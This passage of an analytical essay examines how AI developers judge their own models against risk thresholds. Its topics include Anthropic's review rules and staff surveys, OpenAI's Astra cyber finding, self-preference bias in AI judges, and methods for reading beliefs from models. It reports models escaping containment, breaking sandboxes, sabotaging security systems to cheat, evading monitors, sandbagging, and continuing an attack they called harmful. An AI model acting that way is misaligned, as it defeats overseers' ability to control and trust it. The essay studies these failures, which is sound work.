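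Enforcement cannot explain every retreat. Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy, citing competition, although that policy was not the document it had chosen for compliance with SB 53. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, wrote that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. Enforcement may tempt a company to soften a rule's text, and his account suggests that a demanding rule, even if voluntary, may also tempt a company to soften its findings.

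The evidence supports a limited version of the claim. Two leading developers kept their more specific commitments in voluntary documents and gave the state more general ones, as one would expect from the incentive. Neither case shows that the law made a company less careful in practice. The law also partly covers the voluntary documents, because SB 53 forbids a developer from making misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. A company could therefore face a penalty for publicly claiming to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it, but not for openly announcing that it was abandoning the policy.

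## Readiness judged by the developer or by the model

Every safety framework requires somebody to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Holden Karnofsky's remark about the pressure to judge models incapable concerns this decision. A developer that makes the decision itself can keep a strict rule and never find that it applies. Developers also now give parts of this work to AI models, in some cases to the model being assessed.

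### When Anthropic must call in outsiders

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models. Under Version 3.4 of its policy, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for gaps in it, and the company usually asks some trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy and decides what it means, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterward, and their approval is necessary only if comparisons with competitors played a major part in it.

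Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Redactions are significant if they prevent a reader from meaningfully judging whether the report's conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious.

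The redaction condition is sensible because, if the public version contains everything important, any expert can criticise it and a reviewer with private access adds little. Four parties can invoke the condition, which also makes it hard for one of them to block a review.

The condition about capability is much weaker. An outside reviewer would be most useful if Anthropic had wrongly placed a dangerous model below the threshold, but that same mistake removes the duty to consult one. Suppose Anthropic writes a heavily redacted report on each of 20 models. Five have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic recognises three of them. It must send those three reports to reviewers but can withhold the other two. Based on the cases they had seen, the reviewers would conclude that Anthropic never misses a dangerous model.

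OpenAI's monitoring failed in this way in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had decided how closely to watch each model by estimating how dangerous it was, so when it underestimated this one, it also lost the monitoring that could have revealed the error.

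Anthropic's policy provides other routes to a review. The Trust can request one for any report. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text and can object if they think the public version hides too much. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the Trust's approval, and reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They have 30 days to comment, but they receive the report at about the same time as the board, so their comments will usually arrive after the chief executive has decided. They can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release.

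Anthropic judged in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold. As a result, under Version 3.4, whether a report on such a model must go to outsiders now depends only on redaction.

Anthropic has also sought reviews that its rules did not require. METR examined part of the February 2026 risk report as a pilot and criticized it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review, but it did not, and it removed no text. METR hopes to exclude this veto power from future agreements.

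### Asking the staff

METR's main criticism concerned a survey that Anthropic ran while it still had its threshold for models that could do an entry-level researcher's whole job. Anthropic had tried to use automated tasks to rule out this ability, reasoning that a model with low enough scores could not be close to it. By early 2026, scores were too high to support that argument. The forum essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup in one experimental setup, above the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. But a high score on a narrow task did not show that the model could do a researcher's job, so Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's opinions.

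| Model | Staff asked | Answers about replacing an entry-level researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | None thought the model had crossed the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | After follow-up, 15 put the chance within three months below 50%, and one never answered directly |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance with three months of work on the software around it |

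The Opus 4.5 survey, published in that model's system card, drew mainly on the company's heaviest users of its coding tool. More is known about the Opus 4.6 survey, because Anthropic gave the questions to METR. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

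That option covers every chance from zero to just under 50%, so all 16 people would have ticked it whether they thought the chance was zero or 45%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four changed to the lowest answer. The fifth never gave a direct answer, though Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic had originally reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR called that inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

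Anthropic had good reason to talk to staff who may have misread the question, but it talked only to those whose answers implied more risk. The follow-up could therefore lower the number of worried staff but not raise it, because nobody checked whether others had ticked the lowest box by misreading the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, although it received only summaries of the conversations.

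The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table containing the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The sample was also small, although Anthropic was able to survey 132 of its engineers and researchers for a separate study of how they use Claude.

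METR doubts that people can judge such things accurately even with better questions. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools are long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. So the verdict seems to have been correct, but the survey did little to establish it. Mowshowitz took a similar view at the time in *Claude Opus 4.6*, writing that the release was right but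 that the system for deciding had "broken down". He added that every other company's system was worse.

Less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold. The next survey therefore had no such threshold to rule out, and its results were less reassuring. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives the answers in the last row of the table. Anthropic wrote that it expected the numbers to fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it did not do so this time. Staff also reported that the model made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that it is unclear what this figure means or how much the company believed it.

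For later models, Anthropic put more emphasis on other evidence. In its assessment of Mythos 5, it reported that the model was well below its human engineers, that capabilities were improving at the expected rate, and that METR's external testing was consistent with this. Anthropic still judged the risk from automated research to be low for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's November finding that it had met the threshold does not necessarily contradict these reports, because a large enough acceleration in AI progress meets the threshold even if models cannot replace its staff.

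### A finding that cost OpenAI something

A threshold judged by the developer would be trivially satisfiable in practice if developers always found their models to be below it. OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence that they do not. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

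Astra then got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

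OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from these findings, though some of this followed from the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. The company paused reinforcement learning, a phase of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which it estimated added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered this a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

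A finding against the assessor's own interest is good evidence because the assessor had little reason to invent it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and that its developer would announce a crossing 60% of the time if it had happened but only 1% of the time if it had not.

| How often the developer announces a crossing that has not happened | Chance the model has crossed, after an announcement | Chance the model has crossed, after none |
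|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 15% |
| 20% | 56% | 18% |

With the figures in the first row, a model has almost certainly crossed the threshold if the developer announces that it has. If the developer announces nothing, the chance falls only from 30% to 15%, because this developer doesn't disclose four in ten crossings. The Astra finding is therefore strong evidence about Astra, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI was right about the earlier models it placed below the threshold.

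The second row reflects that an announcement may also benefit the developer, because a "Critical" rating signals to customers and investors that a model is exceptionally capable. OpenAI had other reasons for caution in August, since its models had just attacked another company and California's attorney general was investigating. But it published technical evidence with the rating, so outsiders do not have to judge the rating by OpenAI's motives alone.

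OpenAI also made a judgment in its own favour, that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to permit release. It released the model on 3 September, two days after confirming the Critical rating. The framework had left the safeguards for this level to be specified later, so OpenAI worked out what a Critical model would need while Astra was waiting for release. An outsider cannot easily tell whether OpenAI chose the requirements because they were sufficient or because Astra could meet them.

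Some of the evidence for the safeguards could have gone against the company. In one test, researchers gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, targeted those systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. Sol's failures show that the test can detect this kind of cheating. Astra also refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests designed to get around the model's training, compared with 59% for Sol.

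The test was related to the incident that OpenAI was trying not to repeat, so Astra may have learned to behave well only in similar situations rather than in general. On 9 September OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the test related to training, and added that the absence of failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it was better at controlling its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to try. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

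At launch, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. This reduced the potential damage if OpenAI had misjudged the safeguards.

### Rewriting the framework

According to Constantin, most of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI was rewriting dated from December 2023. It dealt mainly with releases, but the attack on Hugging Face had come from a model still being tested. OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations in the revision.

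OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still writing a framework to make this a rule. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and divided a model's life into research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

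Most of the judging remains inside OpenAI. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that an internal advisory group may check decisions at each stage, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. It is unclear how much the specialists below that level have changed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each type of risk now reported to its head of safety. In November it began a pilot that gives outside assessors access from within the company, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

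An incident on 20 September tested the new procedures. An AI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but by 日本時事新聞's account staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause such activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. The company seems to have missed its own deadline by a wide margin. The incident led to OpenAI's September pause, which lasted until 1 October. The August rule was useful even though OpenAI had written it for itself, because anyone could compare its time limit with what happened.

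### Who declares AGI

OpenAI once had a reason to declare that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and the company gave its own board the power to decide when it had built such a system. Microsoft, its largest investor, had rights only to technology that fell short of AGI, so the board could have cut Microsoft off from everything that came afterwards by declaring AGI.

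The board could interpret the charter's definition in several ways. "Most" could refer to jobs, tasks or wages, and a system might outperform people at a task in a test but not at work. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. That was easier to measure, but a company could meet it with a very popular product that was not generally intelligent.

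In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include systems built after AGI. But OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights to research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The companies did not name the panel's members or publish a test for them to apply.

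The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer settle the matter alone. But it would act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, so if the company built AGI and said nothing, the panel would have nothing to verify. This suited Microsoft, which stood to lose from a premature declaration and could only gain from a late one. People worried about the dangers of AGI would care more about a late declaration, and they were not party to the contract.

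The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of technological progress, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive. Declaring AGI would therefore not end the payments or the licence, so the panel has lost most of its commercial purpose. OpenAI also has less reason to declare AGI early, but the change did not give anyone outside the company a way to establish that AGI had arrived.

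### Judges that favour their own work

Developers are using AI for more of their assessments. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Anthropic warns that once AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

A judge model may rate its own output above another of equal quality, even without intending to deceive. Researchers call this bias self-preference. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported an influential early result in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model to score summaries by itself, the other models and people. In a separate task, they asked each model to identify which summaries were its own.

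When shown two summaries, GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy. Training the two weaker models to recognise their own writing, with only 500 examples, raised their accuracy above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries grew roughly in proportion. This suggests that recognition contributes to the bias, which would make the bias harder to remove by hiding the author's name.

Summaries have no answer key, however, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's preference for its own is deserved. A model that writes better summaries should score them higher. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues therefore used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where answers can be checked. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, mostly because those answers were more often right. But when their own answers were wrong,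 stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to prefer them to correct answers. Having the judge reason at length before giving its verdict reduced this harmful preference.

A model that wrongly judges in its own favour could be confused rather than biased. Suppose a judge compares its own wrong answers with a competitor's right ones on 100 questions and chooses its own 60 times. If it still chooses the wrong answer 55 times when a third model's wrong answers replace its own, most of its errors came from being bad at these questions, and only five of the 60 suggest self-preference.

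Dani Roytburg and colleagues applied this kind of control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the apparent findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Earlier studies therefore probably overstated the bias, though it did not disappear. The correction is less reassuring for a safety assessment, because the judge in the example approved 60 wrong answers out of 100, whether or not self-preference was the cause.

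Breaking a judgment into small, specific questions does not reliably stop a model from favoring its own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), José Pombal and colleagues asked model judges whether outputs met individual requirements that a program could verify. Judges were up to 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output that failed a requirement if the output was their own. On a medical benchmark with more subjective requirements, the bias shifted models' scores by up to ten points. Using panels of judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

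The cleanest way to control for quality is to have a judge assess the same action twice. Dipika Khullar and colleagues did this in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), using coding tasks and tasks in which models operated other software. A model judged an action either later in the conversation in which it had taken it or in a new conversation, where a user presented the identical action. It overlooked risky or incorrect actions more often in the original conversation. Telling the judge that an action was its own did not by itself have this effect. A developer that asks an agent to check its own work before finishing is using the more lenient arrangement, but can easily avoid this bias by starting a new conversation for the check.

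### Blind spots in common

Using a different model as the judge does not help much if the two models learned the same mistakes. Developers often train models using written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to such principles. An AI judge then uses principles to choose between pairs of answers, and those choices guide further training. If the developer later evaluates the model with a judge trained on the same text, anything missing from the text will be missing from both models.

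Suppose a model is trained on principles that forbid lying but do not mention misleading people by leaving things out. The model could learn to give technically true answers that omit a serious risk. A judge with the same training would find no false statements and pass the answers. It would be applying its standard correctly, but that standard, like the model's training, does not cover misleading omissions.

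A gap in the principles that a model shares with its judge can let many more harmful mistakes through. Suppose a model makes 100 harmful mistakes in 1,000 tasks, and the judge misses one mistake in ten. If the judge's misses are unrelated to the causes of the model's mistakes, ten get through. But if 60 of the mistakes come from the shared gap, the judge misses all 60, plus about four of the other 40. A second judge with the same training would catch most of those four but none of the 60. A second judge that lacked the gap and missed one mistake in ten would reduce the total from 64 to about six.

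Judges from other companies may have some of the same gaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test results, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after accounting for accuracy.

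These problems affect the evidence developers use to decide on releases. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of that model's system card is "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision. The second part of his review quotes an example. To check whether Opus 4.6 was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, on tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 random transcripts from several versions of the model for signs of it. A researcher then reviewed the transcripts Sonnet had marked as suspicious.

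That procedure can correct false alarms but not misses, because a person looks at every transcript Sonnet flags and none of the others. As with Anthropic's rule for outside review, the second check begins only if the first one finds something. If Opus and Sonnet had both learned to treat some form of underperformance as normal, the results would look the same as if there had been no underperformance.

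Such judges are useful in practice because people cannot read every transcript, and a judge from the same family can still catch a model that breaks principles they both learned. A model might have learned that it should not delete a user's files, for example, and still delete them during a long task. The judge only has to detect the lapse. It is much less useful for finding out whether the principles themselves are adequate.

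### When a model endorses its own constitution

A developer could also ask the model whether its principles are good ones. Anthropic's 2026 constitution sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic hopes that Claude will, on reflection, come to regard those values as its own. But Anthropic trains Claude on the document and acknowledges that this training shapes Claude's endorsement, so it does not treat the endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. It also says that it wants to know if Claude disagrees, and that it might change its approach as a result.

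Anthropic is stricter about consciousness. It does not count Claude's statements about consciousness as evidence of whether Claude is conscious, because Claude learned how to talk about its inner life partly from human writing and from documents like the constitution. It would count them only if someone found a way to separate them from the effects of training.

Suppose that 98% of models trained on a good constitution would endorse it, and 97% of models trained on a flawed one would endorse theirs. Someone who began with even odds that the constitution was good would be only 50.3% confident after the model endorsed it. Disagreement would change their confidence more, lowering it from 50% to 40%, because 2% of models trained on a good constitution would disagree with it, compared with 3% of those trained on a flawed one. This is also why it makes sense for Anthropic to be more interested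 in objections than in approval.

A model's agreement with its constitution still suggests that the training worked, at least to the extent that the model can recognise and repeat the intended values. It is weaker evidence that the model will act on those values. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether attacking a stranger's software project was harmful, it gave the right answer but continued the attack.

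Agreement would also be stronger evidence if it depended less on training. Researchers could train otherwise identical models on constitutions with deliberate faults, such as a rule to protect the developer's reputation even when doing so harms users. If those models endorsed their faulty constitutions as readily as Claude endorses its own, endorsement would not help distinguish a good constitution from a bad one. If they often objected to the planted faults, Claude's failure to object to its own constitution would be some evidence in that constitution's favor. Opinions from models that had never seen the document would help too, although those models might have learned similar values from similar data.

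A model's specific criticisms are useful without any such experiment. If one of Claude's criticisms is that two passages of its constitution give contradictory instructions, a person can read the passages and check.

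## Interpretations fitted to the system being tested

Checking what a model wants, what it knows or how it reaches its answers is harder than checking a document, because someone first has to interpret the model's behaviour or internal activity. In many such tests, a system passes if researchers can find an interpretation under which it looks right, and they search for one after seeing the system.

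Code-breakers face the same difficulty. Suppose one of them intercepts twelve letters and finds a key that turns them into "attack at dawn". If the sender used a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places, only 25 keys are possible, and it is very unlikely that any of them would produce a sensible message by chance. But if the key has a separate shift for each letter, there are 26¹² possible keys, about 95 quadrillion. One of them turns the same letters into "retreat at six", so finding a key that produces a sensible message doesn't show what the sender wrote.

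If testers allow so many interpretations that every system passes under at least one, choosing an interpretation to fit each system makes the criterion trivial. This can happen without bad faith. Often a computer makes the choice by trying a huge number of interpretations and keeping the one that fits best.

### A utility function for every behaviour

Some arguments about the dangers of AI start from coherence theorems. In the best known of these, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles obey a few consistency rules chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

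An agent that breaks the rules can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. He starts with an apple, pays a penny to exchange it for a cherry, another to exchange the cherry for a banana, and a third to exchange the banana for an apple. He now has the same fruit and three pennies fewer. A capable AI would presumably avoid such losses, so some people concluded that it would maximise a utility function and therefore pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones.

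In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the last step, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let π(h) be what the system in fact does after h. Now define a utility function U over complete histories:

U = 1 if the system does π(h) at every point, and U = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π always gets a U of 1, the maximum, so π maximises expected utility whatever π is. Grace (2021), who defends a link between coherence and goals, illustrates Shah's point with a creature that only twitches on the ground. Under this utility function, the creature wants to make the right twitch in each situation, and it always succeeds.

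Even the fruit trader passes, because U can assign 1 to the history in which he trades in a circle. He fails only if testers restrict the utility functions they accept. If utility may depend only on the fruit and money he ends up with, his choices require a cherry to be worth more than an apple, a banana more than a cherry, and an apple more than a banana, and no set of numbers can meet all three conditions.

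The unrestricted function is also useless for predicting the creature's next twitch, because it only repeats the record of what the creature did. By contrast, the hypothesis that a program wants to win at chess predicts moves in positions the program has not yet encountered, and those predictions can turn out false.

Shah argued that the theorems show advanced AI would have goals only if we also assume that it cares about outcomes. He did not claim that it would lack goals. Critics reply that training makes AI care about outcomes, because developers reward models for results. A model that went round in circles would earn less reward, so training would tend to remove the habit. A forum post, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The two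 sides are fairly close. If training does produce models that pursue outcomes, the evidence comes from how developers train them and how they behave in new situations, since "it maximises some utility function" would be just as true of the twitching creature.

### Wanting exactly what happened

The same function causes trouble when researchers try to work out what people want so that an AI system can help them get it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function, a numerical description of what the person wants. But people make mistakes, so the program also has to infer how well they pursue their aims.

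Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They prove in one line that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, by letting p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

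Suppose a chess player carelessly gives away her queen. Each of these pairs fits her behaviour:

| Planner and reward | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|
| Fallible planner, reward for winning | She wanted to win and overlooked the threat |
| Fully rational planner, reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else | She wanted to give her queen away, and did |
| Planner that ignores rewards, reward of 0 for everything | She wants nothing and moves by habit |
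| Planner that always picks the worst option, reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else | She hated giving her queen away, and always does what she hates |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already knows what the person would do in every situation, and all four pairs still fit, so more observation cannot rule any of them out.

When many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any compatible pair is enough to reconstruct the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three pairs in the table come close to that minimum, because a programmer can build each from the policy with a few extra lines of code. A realistic account of a person needs much more code, because it has to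 specify details such as how much an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe, the extra lines take 100 bits, and the facts about human bias take 50,000. The realistic pair is then 49,900 bits longer than an absurd one, so the rule "prefer the simplest" favors the absurd one. Simplicity also fails to separate the realistic pair from its mirror image, because they differ only by two minus signs. In the mirror image, the person wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and plans in reverse.

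Part of this argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the realistic pair was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. They also conjecture that the realistic pair is complex, because human biases are varied and people disagree about what counts as rational.

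Two of the absurd pairs make people infallible, which is dangerous in practice. If the chess player is fully rational, or wants nothing, the gap between what she got and the best she could have got is always zero. A company could use the fully rational reading to show that any product serves its users' preferences, even an app that keeps them scrolling until three in the morning, because they kept scrolling.

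Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which it cannot learn from behaviour alone. People clearly have such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. One is that chess players usually want to win, which lets an observer call a player's loss of her queen a blunder. The observer has to adopt this assumption before looking at the game, because somebody who inferred the player's aims from her moves would never find a blunder.

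### Searching a model for its beliefs

A model that gives the same false answer under pressure and in neutral conditions can pass an honesty test. Researchers have therefore tried to read beliefs directly from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They seldom know what a model believes, so they want a method that works without labelled examples.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed one called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both. They adjust the activations to remove the difference caused by one text ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Then they train a probe, a simple classifier that uses one direction in the activations to give each text a number between 0 and 1. They interpret this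 number as the probability that the text is true.

The probe learns by minimising a loss, a score for which lower is better. Let p⁺ be its output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text. The loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term penalises inconsistency, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second penalises low confidence, because otherwise a probe could satisfy the first term by outputting 0.5 for every statement.

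| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Inconsistency | Indecision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe for truth would do well on this loss, but so would many others, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Any feature that divides questions into two groups will work, such as whether the question has an odd number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes (h − h)² = 0. The second is also 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe gets a perfect score without representing anything about cats or mammals. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that given any probe and any such feature, there is a probe for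 that feature with exactly the same loss.

These theorems show that the misleading probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a simple probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three language models, repeating each experiment with 50 random starting points.

In the first experiment, the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The methods should have detected whether each review was positive. With the largest model, Chinchilla, the methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. In the second, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on reviews and stated her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and did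 poorly on the reviews themselves.

In a subtler version, the prompt gave examples of Alice's classifications but not her view of the text in question. She classified texts correctly unless they were about companies, which she got wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so it was a matter of chance whether a probe gave the correct answer or Alice's for texts about companies. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer in this experiment.

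An ordinary classifier trained with labels found the correct answers in the activations in every experiment, but the unsupervised methods picked whichever feature stood out most. Requiring consistency seems to have contributed little, because a standard technique that ignores consistency and finds the direction of greatest variation made similar predictions. The wording of the prompt also affected the results, even though the facts stayed the same. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Chinchilla's results improved when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally.

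Part of the method is choosing an interpretation after the fact. The loss treats "true" and "false" alike, so training the probe does not determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that agreed with more of the correct answers, so the reported accuracy could not fall below 50%.

Burns suggested that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, and that people could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and any reasonably coherent set of beliefs satisfies the laws of probability. Stricter consistency tests would eliminate "Banana" and "Shed", but perhaps not a well-informed liar. They are also unsure what their probes found. A probe that seemed to track Alice's opinion may only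 have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one attributed to her.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had much more success with a stronger kind of agreement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), lets a model label a set of examples for itself, for instance by marking solutions to maths problems as true or false. The aim is a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from all the others. If yᵢ is the label on example xᵢ, the score for mutual predictability is

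Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

A model can do well on this score alone by giving every example the same label, even though such labels are worthless. Suppose there are 1,000 claims. If the model labels them correctly and can predict each label from the others with 90% confidence, it scores about −105. If it labels every claim "true", it may predict each label from the other 999 with 99% confidence, which gives a better (higher) score of about −10.

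Wen and colleagues exclude this solution with simple rules of logic. Two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B cannot be better than A. Every violation lowers the score. This penalty alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them as it goes. It starts from about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and occasionally accepts a change that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck.

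When the researchers removed the rules, the labels almost always became identical on Alpaca, a set of comparisons between chatbot responses, but seldom did on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

With the rules in place, models trained on their own labels did nearly as well as models trained on the correct ones, and on Alpaca they did better than models trained on ordinary human judgments:

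| Task | ICM | Training on supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
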